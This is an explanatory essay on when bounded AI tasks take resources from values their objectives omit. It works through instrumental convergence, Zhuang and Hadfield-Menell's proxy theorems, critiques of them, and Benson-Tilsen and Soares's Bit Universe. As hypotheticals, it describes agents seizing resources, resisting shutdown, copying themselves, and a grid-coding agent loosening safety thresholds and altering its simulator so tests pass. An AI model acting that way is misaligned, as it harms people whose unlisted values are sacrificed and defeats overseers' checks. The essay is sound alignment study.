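# When a bounded AI task competes for resources with values its specification leaves out

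## The question and the two main answers

An AI system works towards a goal that somebody has given it, and no such goal covers everything that person cares about. Usually the system does its job without harming the things its goal leaves out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about when to expect harm. Some think that a powerful enough system will take resources away from whatever its goal omits, even if the goal looks small. Others think that only goals without a finishing point have this effect, and that few practical jobs are like that.

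### One request and what it omits

Suppose a traveller types "book me a flight to Lisbon under 400 dollars" into an AI agent, a program that can search websites and pay with a card as well as write text. She has given it a destination and a price limit. She hasn't mentioned that she would rather not leave at four in the morning, or change planes twice to save nine dollars. She hasn't told it to use her own card instead of her sister's, which is saved in the same browser, or to keep her passport number away from unfamiliar websites. She would pay 410 dollars for a fare that included a bag if the 399 dollar fare didn't. She also assumes, without thinking about it, that her calendar, her other bookings and her colleagues' work will stay the same. A human assistant would infer most of this without being told. The traveller could write a longer request, but she would lose patience long before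 she had listed everything.

An *unlisted value* is something people care about that the system's objective does not mention. The system instead works to improve a *proxy objective*, an incomplete measure of what people care about. For a booking agent, this might be "a confirmation email exists, and the price on it is below 400". This proxy differs even from what the user typed, since a confirmation for a flight that the airline has already cancelled would satisfy it.

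### What makes a task bounded

A *bounded task* is a goal limited in scope and time that a system can fully meet with limited effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives nearly the same definition, with "make as many paperclips as possible" as a counterexample. That goal includes every paperclip, anywhere and at any future time. It is an *open-ended objective*, meaning that a system can always do better with more effort and resources and never finishes.

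Nate Soares gives a finer test in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, slides he adapted from a talk by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says a task has four kinds of limits: space, time, fulfillability and effort. The Lisbon request has only some of these limits.

The request is well bounded in space, because it concerns one seat on one aeroplane and a record in an airline's database. It also does well on fulfillability, the condition that some best result exists and the system can reach it. The fare only has to be under 400 dollars, so a 250-dollar ticket fulfils the request no better than a 399-dollar one. If she had asked for "the cheapest flight", this limit would be much weaker, because a fare lower than any the agent has found may turn up tomorrow or on a site it hasn't searched.

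The flaw in her wording is that it gives no deadline or travel date, so if nothing under 400 is on sale today, the agent could keep checking for months. Adding "by six this evening" would fix that.

It is less clear whether the task limits effort. A few searches and a payment are enough if a 380-dollar fare exists, but if none does, no amount of searching will be enough, and she hasn't told the agent when to give up. Even after buying the ticket, an agent built to make success as probable as possible could keep checking that the seat is really hers. Soares illustrates this problem with an enchanted broom filling a cauldron. Whether effort has a limit therefore depends on both the request and how the system fulfills it.

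The task "keep my travel costs as low as possible", by contrast, has no end date, no level that counts as low enough and no limit on how much work to do. Taken literally, it also favours cancelling the trip.

Soares applies the limits to a system's inner parts as well as to its main goal. In the kind of AI he has in mind, the subroutines are tasks too, and nothing is open-ended. Soares (2017) illustrated his concern in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google while he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group. He described a system that has a task-like overall goal but contains a process that optimises memory use. A booking agent could have the same structure. The traveller's request might be bounded, while a routine that stores fares is instructed to make lookups as fast as possible,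 an instruction with no finishing point.

### Taking a resource and breaking something

Say the agent runs on a server at the traveller's office and finds lower fares by running more searches. It starts ten thousand searches, and a colleague's scheduled payroll job on the same machine fails to finish. This is *resource competition*, in which the task gains by taking something that an unlisted value also depends on. The contested resource here is processor time, but in other cases it could be energy, money or somebody's attention.

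Now suppose the agent runs only a few searches, buys the ticket, and overwrites a dental appointment when it adds the flight to her calendar. Losing the appointment does not improve the booking. This is *incidental damage*, which harms an unlisted value without giving the task any resource.

The difference matters because the two harms grow for different reasons. Resource competition grows with the amount a system can put to use. Each extra batch of searches slightly improves the odds of a low fare and leaves less of the machine for payroll, so a more capable agent with the same objective may do more harm precisely by being better at finding fares. Incidental damage grows with carelessness. Nothing about the booking depends on losing the appointment, and an agent that understood the calendar software could avoid the loss at almost no cost. (It would still need some reason to avoid it, and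 a bare instruction to get a ticket supplies none.)

The line can blur, since overwriting the calendar entry perhaps saves the agent the half-second it would take to look for a conflict, and time is a resource of a sort. But the saving is tiny and can't be repeated. The agent gains nothing from wiping a second calendar, whereas a second server would let it search more.

The remedies also differ. One proposed guard against incidental damage is an *impact penalty*, a term in the objective that subtracts points for changing the world more than the task needs. A guard against resource competition might instead limit how hard the system tries. Soares treats "impact measures", for avoiding large unanticipated consequences, and "mild optimization", for not trying too hard, as separate research problems. Arbital likewise separates excess impacts from excess efforts. An impact penalty would also discourage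 the competition if it counted the failed payroll job as an impact, but a designer can't rely on that without knowing what the penalty measures.

Effort does no harm by itself. If the office server would have sat idle all night, running ten thousand searches on it doesn't affect the payroll department. Resources that nothing of value is using are *slack*, and a task can use them without taking anything away from other uses. The task starts to compete with those uses when the system keeps going after the slack runs out.

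### Why resources help with almost any goal

The reason to expect a system to keep going is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, such as resources and self-preservation. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the thesis in 2012, and Thorstad (2026) quotes it in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom first claims that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

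Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a similar case four years earlier. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess would, without special precautions, resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". He called such tendencies drives. A later page on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists the ways a system might get resources that others hold, starting with trade and ending with murder. According to the same page, systems would also look for better ways to use what is already available, such as solar and fusion energy.

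The argument works because resources are general-purpose. More computing power lets a chess program look further ahead, money buys computing power, and energy runs it. Nearly the same resources would help with medical research. Even an agent finding fares to Lisbon could use money to buy better fare data and more computers to watch more websites. The agent doesn't have to value money for its own sake. Soares borrows a similar example about self-preservation from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. If a robot is sent to the supermarket for milk and one path is much safer than the other, it takes the safer path because a wrecked robot can't bring home milk, not because it fears death.

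The strength of these tendencies is a separate question. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to examine agents whose basic desires are randomly drawn. He found that rationality still makes some choices more likely, including options that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's current desires. Individual agents can still differ greatly. Bostrom's statement is also about likelihood, and it includes no figure for how much of a resource an agent would seek.

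### Where the answers part

Both sides can accept that every specification is incomplete and that resources are useful for most goals. They disagree about what a very capable system would do with a modest request.

The first answer is that any goal which omits human values endangers them once the agent pursuing it is capable enough, even if the agent has no malice. In a passage that Soares quotes, Russell describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. For example, an agent told to find the cheapest possible flight has price in its objective, but not departure time, the number of changes or the load on the office server. If a four o'clock departure is a dollar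 cheaper, it books four o'clock. The argument also relies on instrumental convergence: energy, space and computers are useful for almost any goal, and people need them for the things they value. The objective doesn't penalise taking these resources, so the agent is limited only by what it is able to take. A booking agent may be able to take very little, but a system that can outplan its operators could take nearly everything. Soares expects advanced systems whose objectives differ substantially from ours to end up "adversarially competing for control of limited resources". He doesn't think a small goal is much protection, because a system that maximises its probability of success can always find a use for more resources.

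The second answer is that most practical tasks need few resources and leave the rest alone. Booking a flight to Lisbon takes a few hundred dollars and some minutes of computing. Once the traveller has her ticket, a second data centre would add nothing she asked for, and acquiring one would be far more trouble than buying the ticket. The easiest way to do a bounded task is usually the ordinary one, which mostly uses spare resources. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, similarly argues that systems with bounded goals could supply even a comprehensive range of AI services, and Thorstad objects that money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people don't rob banks. Part of this answer has support among people who worry about advanced AI. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes an AI that carries out a series of limited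 orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. Such a system wouldn't need to be as powerful as possible. Its users might also find it easier to describe one safe task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, than to describe everything that matters to human beings. The entry still rates this as a step down only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". On this second view, the danger comes from open-ended objectives rather than from tasks like booking a flight, which are finished once the ticket is bought.

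## A recommender system told to raise two of the four things its owner values

Russell wrote that an optimiser will "often" push omitted variables to extremes, but he did not say when. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for the exact conditions using a small mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their example is a recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, articles or posts a website shows each user. The site's owner wants four things from the system but tells it about only two of them.

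### The model

In the model, a human (any designer) can change the world only through a robot (any AI agent). A state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. For the recommender, *L* is 4: ad revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The human's true utility, U(s), rises whenever any of the *L* attributes rises and the rest stay the same. For the site's owner, utility is A + B + C + D.

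Resources limit which states are possible. A constraint function C(s), which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. It represents the resources used minus the resources available. (C(s) is the constraint, while C alone is content diversity.) For the recommender, A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Because the attributes are squared, each extra unit uses more resources than the one before. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 available, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Each attribute also has a lower bound, or floor.

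The human gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. In the example, ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality. The robot then changes the world incrementally, moving only through possible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only other assumption about this process is that, given unlimited time, it raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

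In the plotted example, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly while the proxy keeps rising. The same thing happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers pick. The example is hypothetical and uses no measurements from a real website, so its value depends on whether the reasoning applies to real ones.

### Why unlisted attributes end at their floors

Their Theorem 1 concerns a robot whose changes eventually settle at a final state. If the proxy always rises when a listed attribute rises, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

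To prove this by contradiction, suppose the recommender has settled with diversity still a little above its floor. Lowering diversity by a tiny amount reduces C(s), which rises and falls with every attribute, and this leaves room in the budget to raise ad revenue slightly. The new state is possible and scores higher on the proxy, which includes revenue and ignores diversity. So the recommender had not reached the proxy's highest value and could not have settled there. The same argument applies to well-being, or to anything else the designers left out.

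Theorem 1 doesn't by itself establish any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where it is optimal. Two attributes, x and y, can't add up to more than 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The robot keeps cutting x to make room for y, and each unit it moves raises true utility by one. It ends with x, the attribute the proxy leaves out, at its minimum, which is also the best available state for the owner.

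Theorem 2 adds a condition that excludes cases like this. Ignoring the floors for now, it requires that for every utility level *u*, the set of states that are within budget and give the owner at least *u* is *compact*. In ordinary space, a compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps pushing the world the same way will therefore eventually reach a state that is either over budget or worse than *u*. Neth's example fails this condition because a robot can lower x and raise y forever without making the owner worse off.

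Where the condition holds, the possible damage has no limit. However low the level *u*, if an unlisted attribute's floor is deep enough, complete optimisation takes the owner to that level or below it. The proof resembles the one for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least *u* to the owner, one scores highest on the proxy. From there, if the floor leaves room, the robot can lower an unlisted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. This makes the proxy higher than in any feasible state worth *u* or more, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually leave all of those states.

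Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If compactness fails, they can construct an incomplete proxy and a route for the robot along which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The condition is most plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the collection is compact. For example, a site with hardly any ads gains a lot from a few more, but a site already full of them must give up a lot of diversity to earn another dollar.

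### The assumptions that carry the result

Both proofs depend on the robot being able to gain revenue by reducing diversity, which requires a shared budget. Suppose instead that revenue and engagement competed for space on the screen, while diversity and well-being depended on the hours of a separate editorial team. The limits might then be A² + B² ≤ 50 and C² + D² ≤ 50. Cutting diversity would free some of the editors' time, but the robot couldn't use that time for advertising. It would raise A and B to 5 each and have no reason to change C or D. The model rules this out by making C(s) rise with every attribute, so that lowering any attribute allows any other to increase.

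The theorems also apply only if the proxy rewards more of every listed attribute, however much there already is, which makes the objective open-ended. They don't cover a recommender that only has to reach a certain revenue.

The last assumption is that the optimisation runs to the end. Neth points out that the results concern only the long run and don't show how fast utility will fall, because the model puts almost no constraints on the robot's route through the possible states. A robot that runs only briefly may stop long before it does any harm.

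Four anonymous referees reviewed the paper for NeurIPS, and their reports are published under its title, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). One complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader could overestimate the theorems. The same referee restated most of the theorems as fairly simple intuitions and couldn't decide whether that was a merit. Another rejected the whole set-up, arguing that engineers build AI for specific and limited tasks and test each objective until the system performs acceptably. That referee also thought that no existing system could perform arbitrary tasks, a claim that is outdated now that agents accept almost any request. The point about limited tasks has held up better, because a task can be limited even when the system doing it is general. The recommender's formulas show how much difference the limit makes.

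### Where the robot stops

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the recommender's starting point only as high in diversity and well-being. The numbers that follow are illustrative arithmetic from their formulas, not figures from the paper. All four floors are 0. (A sum of squares rises with each attribute only if none of them is negative, so floors of 0 also keep the example within the model's rules.)

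Say the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares sum to 100, so there is no slack, and utility is 16. The robot then raises A and B in equal steps, and C and D share the losses equally.

If the robot stops when A + B reaches 10, all four attributes stand at 5 and utility is 20, the highest possible. The task has competed with the unlisted values, since diversity and well-being have each lost 2, but the owner is better off overall. If the robot stops at 14 instead, the state is (7, 7, 1, 1) and utility falls back to 16. Without a stopping point, it continues to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is 14.14.

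The trade-off is by far the worst at the end. Raising the proxy from 14 to 14.14 uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total. At the start, a small rise in A + B lowered C + D by only a seventh of that rise.

Suppose instead that the site starts with slack, at (1, 1, 5, 5), where the squares add up to 52, 48 of the budget is unused, and utility is 12. The robot can then raise A + B to 10 without taking anything from C or D. It has to take from them only if the target is higher. An open-ended proxy still drives C and D to 0, because the robot keeps trading them for A and B after the spare budget runs out.

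| Start | Robot stops at | End state (A, B, C, D) | Utility at start | Utility at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7), no slack | A + B = 10 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 16 | 20 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7), no slack | A + B = 14 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 | 16 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7), no slack | no stopping point | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 16 | 14.14 |
| (1, 1, 5, 5), slack of 48 | A + B = 8 | (4, 4, 5, 5) | 12 | 18 |
| (1, 1, 5, 5), slack of 48 | A + B = 10 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 12 | 20 |
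| (1, 1, 5, 5), slack of 48 | no stopping point | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 12 | 14.14 |

These results depend on assumptions that are not part of the model. One is that the robot raises ad revenue and engagement evenly. If it raised only ad revenue from (1, 1, 5, 5) and left engagement at 1, the slack would run out when revenue reached 7, and the total for the two would be 8 rather than 10. To reach 10, it would need revenue of 9, and C and D would fall to 3 each.

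The robot also has to take no more than it needs. If A + B = 10 counts as finished, (5, 5, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) get the same proxy score, so the target removes the reason to cut diversity but doesn't prevent the robot from doing so. The robot also has to stop once it reaches the target, rather than keep working to make sure of the result.

### How bad the final state is

In the bottom row of the table, optimising an open-ended proxy wipes out diversity and well-being but still leaves the owner better off, with a utility of 14.14 against 12. Neth criticises Theorem 2 for missing such cases, since it guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, which may not be true in practice. In his own example, the two attributes are happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If the robot starts with 2 of each, for a utility of 4, it ends with no beauty and about 4.25 of happiness,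 a slight improvement. If it starts with 3 of each, the same final state is a clear loss.

Neth also finds compactness too demanding, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If the owner's utility can fall only so far, the set of states at least as good as that limit includes every feasible state. That set is unbounded once the floors are set aside, so it isn't compact and the theorem no longer applies, even though the robot may be ruining the site in the same way.

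He proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best possible state keeps at least one unlisted attribute above its floor. When it holds, Theorem 1 guarantees that an open-ended proxy misses the best state. The recommender meets this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). The owner ends up 5.86 short of the best from every starting point in the table.

*Actual Balance* compares the final state with the present one. It holds when some unlisted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy to the end then leaves the owner worse off than doing nothing.

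However, Actual Balance as Neth states it is stricter than it needs to be. The recommender doesn't satisfy it at (1, 1, 7, 7), because a site with no diversity could have 5.77 of each of the other three attributes, for a utility of 17.32 rather than 16. The open-ended proxy still leaves the owner worse off, because it sacrifices well-being too. Neth's informal version, that minimising *all* the unlisted attributes would make things worse, fits this case better.

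### Three remedies and what they cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that keeps every unlisted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at those values, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain for the owner (Proposition 2). Impact penalties are meant to approximate this behavior in practice.

How much the owner gains depends on how many resources are unused. From (1, 1, 5, 5), the robot can raise A and B to 5 each, which is the best possible result, and it doesn't need a target to make it stop there. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it can't raise A or B without taking resources from something else the owner values.

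Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that freezing attributes also requires the robot to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things. One NeurIPS referee doubted that freezing them would be desirable even if it were easy. If a nearby tree is growing and its height isn't on the list, the robot has to keep cutting it back. Likewise, a recommender could prevent users from becoming friends, because friendships would raise community well-being above its recorded level.

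The next idea is to let the human step in at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot is wasteful, for example if it destroys a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. Such a robot still meets the model's requirements because the proxy goes up, and however soon the human steps in, the damage may already exceed the gain. The only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch the robot off at once, which also produces no benefit (Proposition 3). Most of this harm is incidental damage rather than resource competition, since hardly any of the lost diversity becomes revenue.

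Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which never moves to a state if another possible state would score at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. Such a robot may still sacrifice diversity, but only to raise its proxy score. Efficiency accounts for much of the restraint that the worked example had to assume, but it doesn't guarantee the even split, because a robot that raises only ad revenue can also be efficient.

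If the robot is efficient, the human can choose a proxy that helps for a while by listing the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity (Theorem 3). Close enough to the starting point, every increase in this proxy also raises true utility. When the robot is about to leave that neighbourhood, the human measures the sensitivities again and issues a new list.

In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original choice was right at that point. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, the guarantee no longer holds, and the human should stop. If the robot had overshot to (7, 7, 1, 1), the owner would need to tell it to raise diversity and well-being instead of revenue and engagement.

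Combining the methods does better still. In each round, the human lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot freezes the others. Under the paper's assumptions, repeated rounds lead to the best possible state (Proposition 5). From (1, 1, 7, 7), two rounds are enough. The robot first trades diversity for revenue until both are 5, then does the same with well-being and engagement. Neither round does harm, even though the objectives are open-ended, because the two attributes are well chosen and the robot can only trade one for the other.

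All this requires a lot of the human, who needs the true utility function and the constraint to calculate sensitivities. A referee observed that someone who had the true utility function could give it to the robot. Neth makes nearly the same objection, that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. The robot also must not change the world faster than the human can respond, or interfere with the human's ability to update its objective.

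Neth's own suggestion is less demanding. The owner would use the best proxy available, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop the system when they start getting worse. The owner of the site at (1, 1, 7, 7) would see utility rise to 20 and then fall once A + B passed 10, and wouldn't need to know any of the four numbers. Neth admits that the signal may be hard to read, because the harm may show up only after a delay and a decline could have some other cause. His method also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

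### Later models

Including every attribute in the proxy is a natural response to Theorem 1, but it can still fail if the proxy weighs the attributes wrongly against each other. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to such proxies. Its example is a restaurant agent with two goals, serving more meals and satisfying customers. Some proxies that reward both goals still score highest when the agent serves as many meals as it can and customer satisfaction is as low as possible.

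An optimiser that counts every attribute always ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. But their theorem shows that for any point on that frontier, however little the owner likes it, some proxy leads there.

For the recommender, the theorem means that even a proxy counting all four attributes could take the site to (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is only 10. Less extreme errors also do damage. If the proxy adds up the four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, the robot ends with ad revenue of 9.85 and slightly under 1 of everything else. Utility is then 12.81, lower than the 14.14 that results from leaving two attributes out. So when the objective is open-ended, resource competition can do harm even if the proxy omits nothing.

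Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, which they regard as an open problem. They recommend limiting how hard systems optimise, for instance with a quantilizer, which selects from some top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar recommendation without assuming a shared budget. In their model, an agent chooses among a vast number of outcomes using a proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They note that it is unclear whether the scenarios in earlier work, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid.

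One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would be harmless here because it couldn't get its changes accepted.

They then calculate how much information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy would have to contain. The designer needs to describe a long list of good outcomes, because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular one. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a million, the required information grows by a factor of a million. For a coding agent, they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, which makes specifying the whole list infeasible.

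They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if something keeps the agent close to its untrained behaviour, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Value rises with moderate optimisation, then collapses if optimisation goes too far, similar to how the recommender's utility rises to 20 before it falls.

In this model, a target does not offer the same protection. The theorem allows a proxy to give many outcomes the same top score, so it covers a target such as "A + B is at least 10". The agent chooses among tied outcomes by a fixed order unrelated to what the designer wants. The conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of another. A recommender that starts with slack is in a better position because it can reach its target most easily by using the idle budget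 and leaving the rest of the site unchanged.

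## A toy universe in which an agent can burn one region to improve another

A recommender with a target and some slack has no reason to cut diversity, but nothing in its objective stops it from doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that makes this distinction exact. They wanted to formalize Omohundro's argument about resources and to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone. They conclude that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources". Their theorems support this conclusion for a great many goals and also show, less conspicuously, which goals are exceptions.

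### Regions, actions and resources

The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, though it may hold some back, and chooses an action for each region. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back.

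What happens in one region never directly affects the state of another. Regions are connected only through the agent's pool of resources, which it can fill in one region and spend in another. Resources include energy and matter, as well as technology, which the model can represent as something the agent must own before it can take certain actions.

The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe and is a sum with one term per region, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent carries out whichever possible plan gives the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same for every state the region can be in.

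People live in one region, *h*. If the agent is indifferent to *h*, then everything people care about there is an unlisted value, and no event in *h* can by itself change the agent's score. The agent can gain from acting in *h* only through the effects on other regions.

Two more definitions describe how the agent might gain resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to start, but returns everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Strictly, their definition requires every action to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if one step of the model is long enough for them to generate the energy used to make them. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources at the start.

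### Permission and incentive

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that is indifferent to some region and has an optimal plan. If the region offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources this plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.

The proof adds the free lunch to the original optimal plan. The free lunch uses only idle resources and returns them at every step, so the rest of the plan works as before. The agent doesn't care what happens to the region, so total utility is unchanged and the new plan is also optimal. This holds whichever optimal plan the agent started with.

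This theorem shows that the agent can take the region's resources without doing worse by its own standards. The original plan, which left the region alone, may be just as good.

Theorem 2 shows when an agent has an incentive to take resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let *u* be the best result the agent can reach in all the other regions without resources from this one. Suppose the region has a cheap lunch that is compatible with some plan for the rest of the universe, the lunch yields the resources this plan needs, and the plan achieves more than *u*. Then *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region, because a plan that takes nothing from it can achieve at most *u* elsewhere.

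Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. The most the agent could lose there is the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the better plan beats *u* by more than that, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region. Some concern for people therefore doesn't protect them if the agent can gain enough elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their theorems to look trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful because they state conditions that readers can check against a particular goal.

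### The Bit Universe

The paper's own example is the *Bit Universe*. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for something disordered and useless. At each step the agent can burn one bit in every region. Burning permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and gives the agent one unit of energy. The agent can also spend a unit of energy in a region to flip one 0 or 1 there. Its utility is the number of ones in the final state, weighted by region.

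Burning a bit is a free lunch, because an agent with no energy at all can do it.

Suppose the weight on h is zero and the agent cares about every other region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions contain at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all of h's bits, or all but one. This is because any plan that leaves two bits of h intact can be improved. If a zero remains outside h, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that zero into a one. If no zero remains outside h, the agent must have burned some bit there. It could have spared that bit by burning one from h instead, and used the other bit from h, if necessary, to turn the spared bit into a one.

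Suppose each region has ten bits and the regions other than h contain twelve zeros in total. The agent does best by burning all ten bits of h and one of the twelve zeros, and flipping the other eleven zeros to ones. For every two bits it left alone in h, it would flip one fewer zero.

Giving h a positive weight changes what the agent does there, but the agent still doesn't leave the region alone. It ends with at most one zero in h, because if two remained, it could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. People living in h might have preferred to keep the zeros. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, suggests that designers could raise the weight on h. The agent would then bring energy into the region instead of draining it, but would still spend that energy on ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful agent is likely to relate to human preferences in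 the same way, since those preferences are complicated and don't follow from what the agent counts.

### A target of eight, nine or ten

The Bit Universe agent's objective ends only when the universe runs out of zeros, but the theorems allow any utility function over a region's states, including one with a ceiling. The following example uses the rules of the Bit Universe but does not appear in the paper.

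Region *a* has ten bits, six ones and four zeros. The only other region, *h*, also has ten bits, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy. It scores 1 if region *a* ends with at least *k* ones, and 0 otherwise.

For k = 8, the agent burns two of the zeros in a and uses the energy to flip the other two. Region a now has 8 ones and two X's, and the agent has its full score without touching h.

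For k = 9, the agent has to turn three of the four zeros into ones, which takes three units of energy. That leaves only one zero to burn. Burning a one doesn't help, because region a can't lose more than one bit in total, so the agent needs two units from h. For k = 10, the agent has to turn all four zeros into ones and can't burn anything in a, so all four units have to come from h.

| Target k | Flips needed in a | Bits to burn in a | Bits needed from h | Does h allow a better outcome? |
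|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

Up to k = 8, the third condition of Theorem 2 fails because the best score without h is already 1, and energy from h cannot raise it. Theorem 1 still applies, so plans that burn some or all of h are also optimal, but they are no better than the plan that leaves it alone. At k = 9, the best score without h drops to 0, the condition holds, and every optimal plan burns at least two of h's bits. The agent's ability and its attitude to h are the same in both cases, and only the number of required bits differs.

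Benson-Tilsen and Soares overlook this case in their verbal summary, where they write that an agent with no preferences about a region "will strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". At k = 8, burning h yields net resources, but the theorems don't imply that the agent will burn it. The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*, a reposted announcement of the paper, is more careful. It says that the agents nearly always try to extract resources from such regions, provided that the usefulness of the resources outweighs the cost of extraction. The resources are of no use to the agent with a target of 8, so it doesn't meet this condition.

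Replacing the target with "as many ones in a as possible" gives the same result as k = 10, because region a has room for only ten ones. The agent needs four bits of h and has no use for the other six. So an agent given an instruction with no stated limit can still run out of things to do, if the instruction concerns something small enough. The near-total destruction of h in the original example depends on the agent having at least ten zeros to improve elsewhere.

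### What decides when nothing is at stake for the agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open which optimal plan their agent picks because they are interested in the whole set. So for k = 8, the model does not determine what happens to h, which does not make h safe. If the agent picked at random among the 1,024 possible combinations of bits to burn in h, from none to all, it would spare the region completely once in 1,024 times and burn five bits on average.

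A small penalty on each action limits the damage to region h to two bits but doesn't prevent it. Suppose every burn and every flip slightly lowers the agent's utility. The agent then stops at two burns and two flips, the fewest that get region a to 8 ones. But it could take both units of energy from h instead of from the two spare zeros in a, because the penalty is the same. For h to be safe, burning there has to carry a slightly larger penalty than burning in a. In practice, taking resources from elsewhere often does require more effort. An agent booking a flight already has a computer to run on, while using a colleague's machine would require a password and an explanation.

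A slight concern for h is more effective, as long as the agent has no incentive to overcome. Let each intact bit in h add a thousandth of a point to the agent's score. At k = 8 it now burns the spare zeros in a and leaves h whole, because even a thousandth of a point is more than h has to offer. At k = 9 the same concern is worthless. The two bits from h cost the agent 0.002 and bring it 1, so it would leave them alone only if each were worth more than half a point. (Theorem 3 proves the taking only for values below a tenth of a point, where all ten bits together are worth less than the gain. Between a tenth and a half the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent burns the two bits anyway.)

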